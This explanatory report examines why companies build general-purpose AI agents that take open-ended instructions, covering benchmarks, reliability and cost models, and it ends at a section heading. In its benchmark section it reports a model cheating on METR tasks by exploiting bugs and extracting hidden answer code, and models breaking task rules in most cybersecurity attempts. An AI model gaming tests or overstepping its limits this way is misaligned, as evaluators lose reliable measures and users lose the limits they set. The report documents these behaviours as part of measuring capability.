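# Commercial incentives to build general-purpose AI that accepts open-ended instructions

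## What is a general-purpose AI that accepts open-ended instructions?

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of task, including some that its developer never planned for. Specialised AI, also called narrow AI, does one task or works in one field. For example, it might label X-ray images or play chess. Since 2020, companies have sold general-purpose systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that take requests in ordinary language. Many of these requests are open-ended, meaning that the user states an aim and leaves the system to decide the steps and often the measure of success.

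The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading system of this kind from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. A company with that much to spend could instead build a set of specialised products, or a general system that only answers questions. Whether it has good commercial reasons to go further depends on which of three properties it would increase, and people often confuse them. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do. Openness is how much a request can leave unstated. Autonomy is how much the system does between human checks. A company can increase one of these without increasing the others as much, and it may make money from one and lose money on another.

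### Breadth, openness and autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees, whereas some well-known classifications sort AI systems into only two categories, narrow and general. Their scale runs from mastering one task, such as a single game, without being able to do even closely related ones, through handling families of related tasks and then groups of very different ones, to doing the whole range of human cognitive work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, presents this scale alongside another that grades how well a system performs across tasks, where "expert" means at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults. The two scales measure different things, since a system may attempt nearly any task but do many of them badly.

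There is no settled scale for how open-ended an instruction is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the complexity of the goals a system can pursue, and their top grade includes the ability to "interpret underspecified objectives". But a complex goal can still be fully specified. Winning at Go takes an intricate sequence of moves, yet the rules define exactly what a win is. *From Prompts to Context* (2026), a framework for people who work with generative AI, comes closer to measuring open-endedness. At its lowest level, a person gives tightly specified instructions for a bounded piece of work. At its highest, she gives mainly goals, constraints or criteria of success, and the system plans the rest. However, the framework doesn't measure open-endedness alone, because the system at the highest level also works with less supervision.

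*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed a system to run without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from ability, so a capable system need not be autonomous. It illustrates this with five levels at which the same model, with the same tools and computer, could handle a request to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT appeared. At the first level, the user is an operator who plans the work herself, while the system suggests search terms, summarises a report when she clicks a button and completes her lines of code. At the second, she is a collaborator who edits the system's draft plan, delegates the reading, does the data analysis herself and can take back any part of the job. At the third, she is a consultant. The system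 plans and works over long stretches and asks her about directions and references. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to take over the work herself. At the fourth she is an approver, and at the fifth an observer.

That range runs from tool AI to agents. Tool AI, in the strict sense, only returns information or advice and leaves every action to a person. An agent plans and takes a series of actions towards an aim, using software or machines, with little supervision between steps. Aguirre (2025) argues in the essay *Keep the Future Human* against building autonomous general-purpose AI that outperforms people. He describes a spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents, but uses "tool AI" more loosely, for powerful systems that stay under firm human control, so he counts some narrow agents as tools.

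Three requests help to distinguish the properties. Two are everyday requests, "translate this sentence" and "plan and book my trip". The third, from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, is to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) quotes it as an example of the general instructions that developers want agents to accept. Suleyman meant it as a test of machine ability. The work involves devising an original product, writing an e-commerce business plan, finding manufacturers and putting the item on sale (Fortune, 2023).

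| Request | Breadth it needs | What it leaves unstated | Work between human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate this sentence | One kind of task | Very little, apart from tone | One answer, which a person reads at once |
| Plan and book my trip | Several kinds: searching, comparing, scheduling, paying | Most of the steps, and much of what makes a trip good | Anything from a draft itinerary to every booking |
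| Turn $100,000 into $1 million | Many kinds, from product design to dealing with suppliers | Nearly every step, and the limits on how to do it | Up to several months of trading |

The trip and the retail venture are open in different ways. Suleyman's request defines success to the dollar but doesn't say how to achieve it. The method for booking a trip is familiar, but the standard for success is vague, since only the traveller knows whether she would prefer a cheap flight at dawn or an expensive one at noon. Hadfield and Koh compare the difficulty to what economists call incomplete contracts. Just as no employer can write down what an employee should do in every circumstance, no developer or user can spell out every preference for a machine. They leave open when an AI agent should fill the gaps itself and when it should check with a person.

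Many real systems are high on one property and low on another. Aguirre points out that a top chess program may play moves no human could predict, but it will do nothing except play chess. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy and breadth. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for breadth. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot that could only answer, gets 2 and 3. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 and 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to tools such as a browser, gets 3 and 3. These grades are judgements rather than measurements, but it is hard to dispute that the car acts more independently than the chatbot and can do fewer kinds of task.

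### How developers make one

Developers build these systems in stages, and each stage contributes mainly to one of the properties. Breadth comes from pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous collection of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and uses it to train a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. For text, the network is trained to predict what comes next, and after each attempt the training program adjusts the numbers to improve the prediction slightly. Bengio and colleagues describe training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The material includes examples of people translating and doing arithmetic, so a network that predicts it well has to pick up something of how both work, even though the developer sets neither as a task.

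Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. If given a question, it may continue with more questions, because a web page might do that. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed this problem to the difference between predicting the next piece of a web page and doing what a user asks. They developed a three-step remedy at OpenAI, using its GPT-3 model.

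1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good responses to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 requests.
2. The contractors ranked competing outputs for some 33,000 requests. From the rankings the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer.
3. The researchers then adjusted the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, so that its outputs earned higher scores from the reward model. This step used a further 31,000 requests and no new human labels.

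A model's ability to accept open-ended instructions depends heavily on this stage, in which contractors rank its responses. One illustrative request in the paper is for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and it doesn't specify how long, frank, or practical the ideas should be. The model learns what to assume from the contractors' rankings, so it may fill the gaps wrongly for a user with different tastes.

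Later systems go through further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program runs the model's code or compares its answer to a math problem with the correct one, and the outcome becomes the reward. Developers also train models to break a problem into smaller steps and write out their working before they answer, which helps with any request that doesn't specify the steps.

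To make an agent, the developer wraps the model in ordinary software called scaffolding. This software gives the model the user's goal and a list of tools, such as a browser, a file store and a program for running code. The model outputs which tool to use and how, and the software carries out that step and adds the result to the model's input. This loop repeats until the model outputs that the job is finished or a person stops it. A chatbot and an agent can use the same model, and the developer chooses where in the loop a person must give approval.

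### From single functions to open requests

In June 2020, OpenAI opened a commercial interface to GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020). It contrasted the product with most AI systems, which served one use, and described it as a general "text in, text out" service for almost any task in English. Customers "programmed" it by showing it a few examples of what they wanted, with success that varied with the difficulty of the task. In a later post about licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft, OpenAI called the interface its first commercial product and reported tens of thousands of applications.

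From the start, the company sold general-purpose AI but restricted what customers could do with it. It was warier of open-endedness than of generality. It reviewed each proposed product before launch and asked, among other things, how open-ended the product was, because it considered products that generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts especially easy to misuse.

GPT-3 also responded poorly to plain instructions, and its customers seldom sent any, so Ouyang and colleagues had to ask their contractors to write the first batch. They called the retrained models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. This mattered commercially because a model more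 than a hundred times smaller should cost far less to run. The raters were people the company had hired and screened, but a preliminary check with contractors who had supplied no training data found about the same preference, so the result was not just due to the models learning the tastes of the people who trained them. InstructGPT still made up facts and accepted false premises.

The same research includes early data on what people asked instruction-following models to do. In one of its datasets, about 46% of requests were for generating text, 12% were open questions and 11% were for brainstorming. Classification and extraction, which suit single-purpose software well, together made up about 5%. The requests came from a web page where customers tried out the models, and the dataset excluded traffic from finished products, so the figures reflect curiosity at least as much as paid work.

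ChatGPT followed in late 2022 and put an instruction-trained model behind a chat window that anyone could use. By early 2026, at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems, according to Bengio and colleagues. After ChatGPT, companies began releasing agents, which are products that can act for the user. Hadfield and Koh date OpenAI's first agent, Operator, to January 2025. It used a web browser as a person does, by typing, clicking and scrolling. Codex, an agent for software jobs with many steps, came out in May. Products called agents may still need a good deal of supervision. Feng and colleagues place Operator only at their second level of autonomy, where user and system share the work. By 2026 the market also included Manus, an agent that searches the web, writes software and makes purchases online, and Anthropic's Claude Code, though the release of such products does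 not show how reliably they work.

### What counts as an incentive

A commercial incentive to build such a system is the profit a company can expect from it, compared with the profit it can expect from the best alternative:

incentive = expected profit from the general, open-ended system − expected profit from the best alternative

Expected profit here means the average profit over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Profit is revenue minus the fixed cost of creating the product, the marginal cost of each use, and the likely cost of failures, such as refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. The alternatives include a line of specialised products, a general system that only gives advice, a product built on another company's model, and staying out of the market. A company therefore has no incentive to build a general system, even a profitable one, if something narrower would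 make more money. It can also have a strong incentive to build a system that loses money for years, if it has good grounds to expect large profits later.

Companies can also have reasons besides profit to build general-purpose AI. In 2020 OpenAI described commercial products as one way to pay for its larger aim, artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work) that benefits everyone. A company with an aim like that might build general systems even where the difference above is negative, so its building them is only weak evidence that they are profitable.

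## How well do today's systems carry out open-ended requests?

Today's systems often complete jobs that would take a skilled person several hours when the instructions are complete and a program can check the result. They fail much more often when a request leaves important things unstated and a person judges the result. Customers who have to check and repair the output will pay less for it, which reduces a company's incentive to build such a system.

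### Tasks that a program can check

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. On a web page that it updates, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with full instructions, and a program scores the results. For most of them, METR pays professionals to do the task as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve to the outcomes:

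probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks the model can do, not how long the model works. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

The 50% figure can mislead anyone who needs dependable work. In August 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). Extending the curve through those two points gives 95% success only on tasks shorter than four minutes. That figure is an extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish horizons for very high success rates, which would take many more short tasks to measure.

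At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success still varies from task to task. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer can't easily tell in advance which group her request belongs to.

Horizons have since grown much longer. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model's 80% horizon at 4 hours.

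METR warns that its time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, mainly because it has too few long tasks. In the current set, which METR (2026) described in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. If a model completes most of the long tasks, there is little evidence of where it would start to fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the rate of growth hardly changed, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would turn a 10-hour horizon into anything from about 4 to 23 hours.

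A program that checks results can also reward the wrong thing. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The 24-fold gap between the lowest and highest figures comes entirely from how the cheating attempts are scored. A customer who sees only the finished product must also judge whether the model did what was asked, usually without a team of reviewers to look for tricks.

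### Finishing office work

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests whether agents can finish long pieces of work on a computer. Its 108 jobs take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. An agent receives a high-level goal and a working desktop, with files and imitation versions of services such as email, banking and team chat. When the agent stops, the evaluation software compares the computer's final state with about 27 checkpoints per job. A language model judges the parts that a fixed rule can't settle, such as whether an email suits its context, and these make up about 12% of the total score.

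The researchers report a partial score, which is the average credit across all jobs, and a binary score, which is the percentage of jobs with full credit. An agent that met 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every job would have a partial score of 96% and a binary score of zero. In June 2026, the best performer, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and a binary score of 20.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 49.5% and 13.0%. On a version of the older OSWorld test, whose jobs take a person roughly two minutes, Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%. On the new test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the jobs that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

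Half-finished work is worth something if the user can see what is missing. A missing slide might be easy to add to a presentation, but an error in one account code could get an expense claim rejected, and finding it could take as long as filling in the form. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempted job, or about $350 per completed job after dividing by its completion rate. The second figure ignores the value of partial work, but also the cost of checking which jobs the agent completed.

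Newer models probably do better for less money. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional jobs in real software, for a model released in November. The model's partial score was 5.2 percentage points above its predecessor's, at less than a third of the cost. But comparisons between papers need care because researchers don't always use the same jobs. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, gives results for an 82-job subset of *OSWorld 2.0*.

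### Work that people judge

Other tests use human judges instead of a program. OpenAI researchers built one, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from the work of professionals in 44 occupations with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare a model's output, such as a document or a spreadsheet, with a professional's work on the same task. The researchers found that the best models were approaching the experts in quality and improving roughly linearly over time. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI's November model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal successor to the test. That gain does not show how often the newer model matches an expert.

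The result is good evidence that models can produce professional documents when someone has already set the assignment, but weaker evidence that they can take over a project. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 whole projects, mostly from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. The projects, which included game development, architecture, animation and data analysis, took a person a median of 11.5 hours and had a median price of $200. Each AI agent received the client's brief and the input files. Trained judges compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

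In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Several generations of models have come out since, so this result is weak evidence about current systems. The judging method is still informative. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. So they asked the judges for an overall verdict instead, and the judges agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

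More recent models show the same weakness on a newer test. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, published GDPx in November 2026 because it thought GDPval, which was designed before agents were common, was out of date. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, and reports a best score of 12%. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (Tamindir, 2026), a Turkish-language article, lists the leaders as Claude Opus 5.5 at 12%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%, with up to eight hours for each task. No model scored above zero in law, and only one did in finance, where an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files.

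These scores understate how useful the models are. The designers wanted tasks that leading models would rarely solve, and the companies that supplied the tasks sell training data to AI developers, so they have something to gain from showing that models still need it. Kan and colleagues add that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in some fields. In 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts on the test, according to Tamindir, the models broke at least one of the task's rules. This result affects customers more directly, because a company that hands over an open-ended job needs the agent to respect limits as well as reach the goal.

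METR has also begun to measure judgement. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design a new test for AI models, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

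### Work inside AI companies

The tests above are all somewhat artificial, but AI companies have started to publish figures on how agents perform in the companies' own daily work, where the requests are real and the users know the systems well. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

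The same report found that more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian-language article *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026). The figure covers only successful tasks, so agents completed a smaller share of all tasks alone than it might suggest. If agents succeeded on 60 tasks out of 100, for example, and people intervened in more than half of those, the agents would have completed fewer than 30 alone. An intervention might be anything from a one-line clarification to rescuing a failing task, so the figure doesn't measure how much labour the agents saved.

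A November follow-up under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates unaided success directly. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks and from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks. Agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that some work looked complete but contained mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own products, but they are much less favorable than its test scores.

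Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that METR's chart gives a false picture of practical ability. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The horizons he projects from a general index of AI ability are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task. Someone who already knows the project can be much faster, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. Naam also raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. That is fair if the aim is to isolate the model's skill, but ambiguity is normal in open-ended requests, and users still experience those failures as failures of the product.

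### Why the scores differ so much

The tests differ in length, field and date, so a gap between two scores can have several causes. METR's follow-up work made a cleaner comparison and found that agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. Code can pass every automatic test and still be badly organised or undocumented, and a colleague would notice even if nobody had asked for tidy code or documentation.

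Training also favors tasks that are easy to check, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Models therefore get the most practice on the kind of task that automatic tests contain.

But automatic checking alone doesn't make a task easy. Agents complete few of the jobs in *OSWorld 2.0*, even though software does most of the scoring. Those jobs are hard because the request doesn't contain everything the agent needs. Some of the missing information is in old files or emails, some arrives during the work, and in a few jobs only the user has it. METR's tasks, by contrast, give the agent a full specification at the start.

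### Where a request can go wrong

*OSWorld 2.0* includes a task in which an agent must file a user's travel expenses on an old-fashioned reimbursement website, and it shows where agents tend to fail.

The agent first has to interpret the request. She hasn't said which charges belong to the trip, and some details the form requires, such as her employee information, appear only in a previous claim. The receipts may also conflict with the bank record in ways only she can explain. A good assistant would stop and ask, but the researchers found that agents tend to guess. On the six jobs where asking the user matters, Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%, though six jobs are too few for a precise comparison.

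The agent then has to plan its work. The company's guidelines specify account codes and the documents to upload, so the agent should read them before it fills in the form and follow them for the rest of the job. Agents often lose track of such constraints along the way. They do better at individual actions such as clicking buttons, typing and writing code, which cause few of the failures.

Then an email arrives that changes what she can claim. An agent that has already decided on the amount has to notice the message and revisit work that was correct when it was done. Many agents miss new information like this. The models also spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and fixing them.

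Finally, the agent has to decide when the job is done. It should check the finished form against the guidelines and the receipts before submitting it, but agents often skip this step. They may also do damage that wouldn't show up in the form. In another of the jobs, an agent uploaded a software project as the user had asked, but leaked a secret access key in one of the files. The user hadn't thought to forbid this.

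### How errors compound

A long job gives an agent many chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the job, then an n-step job succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time. The single-action version of Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps on *OSWorld 2.0*. A job of that length would succeed about 4% of the time at 99% per step, and would need about 99.8% per step to succeed half the time.

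But most errors aren't fatal. A programmer who mistypes a command sees an error message and types it again, and an agent can do the same. If the agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors, the chance that a step leaves lasting damage falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). Repair then has a large effect on long jobs, as these figures for 99% success per step show:

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 300 steps |
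|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 5% |
| Half | 61% | 22% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 74% |

METR's original paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use. An agent can keep correcting a draft, but it can't take back a payment or a leaked key, and it won't fix an error it hasn't noticed. Some open-ended jobs are therefore much riskier to delegate than others of the same length.

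The calculation also assumes that errors occur at random. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest otherwise, since it always succeeded or always failed on many of them, and random errors would more often produce mixed results across repeated attempts. Consistent failure suggests that the model lacks some knowledge or skill, in which case neither trying again nor reducing the rate of slips will help much. Customers need consistent success to be able to rely on a model. IBTimes UK reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts.

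### Can current methods become reliable?

Some researchers doubt that more training of the same kind will be enough. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, argues that errors compound in language models because they produce answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n tokens avoids this with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun favours systems that learn how the world works and predict the results of their actions before acting.

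The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on others, and that reliable general systems will therefore also need explicit symbols and rules.

LeCun's calculation is correct if e is fixed and errors are permanent, but the evidence is against both assumptions. On its current tasks, METR measured a 50% horizon of less than 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than three years later. That growth would be hard to explain if models couldn't become more accurate or recover from mistakes. It doesn't show that the improvement will extend to tasks without clear criteria.

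Marcus's objection is harder to test. He would expect the very uneven scores on GDPx and in OpenAI's own work, but so would someone who thinks developers have simply trained their models more on checkable tasks. Later results could help distinguish the two explanations, because if training is the cause, performance on work that requires judgement should improve once developers find good ways to reward it. Commenting on METR's November results, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and said that understanding why would take much more work, Newsroom America reports.

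OpenAI's internal record partly supports each side. Agents' unaided success on its longer research tasks, which are messier than most test tasks, nearly tripled in seven months. But Naam finds that the length of task they complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The 80% measure is more relevant to a company that wants to sell agents that work unsupervised. Such agents could become reliable even if Marcus is right, because an agent that runs a program to check its figures already combines a neural network with explicit rules.

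## Why build one general system instead of many specialised ones?

A general system is expensive to build but comparatively cheap to extend to another task. A specialised system costs less to build, but its developer has to pay for another one whenever customers want something different. The cheaper option therefore depends on how many tasks a company wants to cover and how often customers will use each one.

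### The cost of covering many tasks

Suppose a general system costs F to create and a further amount, a, to adapt to each task. Adapting it might mean writing instructions, connecting it to a customer's data and testing the results. A specialised system costs S per task. To cover n tasks, a company pays:

general route = F + na

specialised route = nS

The general route is cheaper when F is less than n(S − a).

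The figures in this example are invented. If F is $1 billion, S is $5 million and a is $0.2 million, the general route saves $4.8 million per task, so it breaks even at 209 tasks. At 100 tasks, the specialised systems would cost $500 million and the general one $1.02 billion. At 1,000 tasks, the specialised systems would cost $5 billion and the general one $1.2 billion.

Many tasks would never earn back the $5 million cost of a specialised system, although the comparison assumes that every task is worth covering with either approach. If each task were worth only $1 million to the company that serves it, nobody would build specialised systems for them. A general system would still make $0.8 million on each after the cost of adaptation, and would recover its $1 billion cost after 1,250 tasks. Economists call tasks like these the long tail, a very large number of uses with few customers each,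 such as turning a parish register into a spreadsheet or rewriting a letter to a landlord.

Open-ended instructions help a company serve the long tail of uncommon tasks because users do much of the adapting. They describe the task in their own words, supply the documents and correct the first attempt, so the developer may pay almost nothing to serve a request it never foresaw. If an engineer had to set up each task, adapting a general model would cost much more. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to sell systems that accept open-ended instructions as well as handle many kinds of task.

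### Heavy use favours specialised systems

General models are usually larger than a single task requires, so each query costs more to serve. Call the extra cost d. If customers send q queries for a task over the system's life, using the general model adds dq to the bill. Once the general model exists, its owner can't get F back, so only the costs still to come matter. It is then cheaper to specialise when:

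q > (S − a) / d

If the general model costs one cent more per query, the threshold with the same invented figures is 480 million queries, or about 1.3 million a day over a year. Spam filtering for a large email service would easily exceed that, but most office tasks would fall far short.

Serving costs also affect the decision to build a general model. If every task attracts 100 million queries, the extra cent per query cuts the saving on each task by $1 million, so a general model needs 264 tasks to break even instead of 209.

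The venture capitalist Phin Barnes puts the serving-cost argument more strongly in *The Real Value of AI Isn't General Intelligence* (2024). He says that most of the money will be in narrow, cheap models, because a manufacturer doesn't need its AI to write poetry while controlling robot arms. The manufacturer does pay for that unused ability, through d, but how much this matters depends on the number of queries. A robot arm may need a decision many times a second, which makes even a tiny d expensive. The same manufacturer's quarterly letter to its suppliers needs only a few queries, so a specialised model for writing it would be a waste of money.

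Developers of general models can also reduce d by selling smaller versions. Harvey, which sells AI for legal work, lists three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on its help page among the models it uses. A smaller version keeps the breadth but loses some quality, so it can take over some heavily used tasks that would otherwise justify a specialised system. The cost model therefore predicts a mixed market, with general models serving the long tail and specialised ones serving the heaviest uses. The boundary between them moves whenever S, a or d changes.

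### Does learning many tasks improve each one?

The calculation so far applies when both kinds of system do each task equally well. If the specialised system's answer is worth g more per query, specialising pays when q(d + g) exceeds S − a. An answer worth two cents more would lower the threshold in the invented example from 480 million queries to 160 million. If the general system's answer were worth one cent more instead, the gain would cancel its extra serving cost, and no number of queries would justify specialising.

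General systems may give better answers than specialised ones because tasks share skills. A model that reviews contracts has to follow long sentences, do arithmetic and know how businesses work, and it can learn all of this from text that has nothing to do with contracts. The benefit should be largest in fields with little data of their own.

There is a mathematical argument for pooling too. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, oppose generality but present Stein's paradox as a serious argument on the other side. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate three or more unrelated quantities and has one noisy measurement of each. The obvious method is to take each measurement, x, as the estimate of its own quantity. She will do better on average by multiplying all k measurements by a common factor:

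1 − (k − 2)σ² / (sum of the squared measurements)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. With ten measurements whose squares sum to 20 and a noise variance of 1, the factor is 0.6. This method has a lower expected total squared error than estimating each quantity separately, whatever their true values are.

However, the guarantee covers the total error, so the estimate of any one quantity can get worse. This means the guarantee doesn't prove that a model trained on everything will beat a specialist at the specialist's own task. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the result doesn't account for computation, of which the pooled method may need much more, and that it assumes all the data are safe to learn from. A system that combines details from different sources can reveal private information, and pooling data gives an attacker more places to plant false examples. Experiments are therefore needed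 to find out whether breadth improves performance on a particular task.

### Finance and medicine in 2023

Two comparisons from 2023 strongly influenced opinion on this question. The first involved BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained partly on financial text. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that it outperformed models of similar size without losing general ability because of its financial training. GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, became public in the same month, March 2023.

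*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT, GPT-4 and smaller models trained for one task each. The scores below are out of 100.

| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Smaller model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in financial news and posts | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
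| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial data | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of these four tasks, by a wide margin on the questions that required calculation. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's greater size may be the reason. If so, the result shows that a much bigger general model can beat a smaller specialised one, but not that breadth itself helps. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, because it pays for the bigger model by selling to many markets.

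The smaller models did best on headlines and names, where the set of possible answers is short and fixed. But they depended heavily on training data that resembled the test. The name-finding model scored 83 after training on similar financial documents, but only 17 after training on general text. A company that relies on such a system has to keep paying for new training data as its documents change, and this cost belongs in S.

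Google made its specialised medical model, Med-PaLM 2, by fine-tuning a general model, which means training it further on examples from one field. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The general model GPT-4 scored 81.4% when its prompt included five fixed examples. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports raising GPT-4's score to 90.2% without retraining it.

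The Medprompt method has GPT-4 write out its reasoning for each question in a bank of exam questions with known answers, and discards any reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. For each new question, a program finds the five most similar questions in the bank and adds them to the prompt with their answers and reasoning. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer. Med-PaLM 2's method, by comparison, used up to 44 model calls per question.

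Nothing in Medprompt is specific to medicine. Nori and colleagues tested it on eight exam sets in other fields, including accounting, law and nursing, where it improved on plain prompting by an average of 7.3%, compared with 7.1% in medicine. In the cost model, a company can therefore pay for one method of adaptation and use it to lower *a* for many tasks. The method still needs answered questions for each field, so *a* doesn't fall to zero.

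Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the result has limits, chiefly that choosing among four answers is very different from treating patients. Nearly all of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells products based on OpenAI's models. Med-PaLM 2 was also an adapted general model, so the study compared two ways of adapting general models. A follow-up, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), describes a longer trend towards general models. When models were small, training them from the start on medical text was crucial, but larger general models later did better on medical tests without it.

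### Harvey's changes of course

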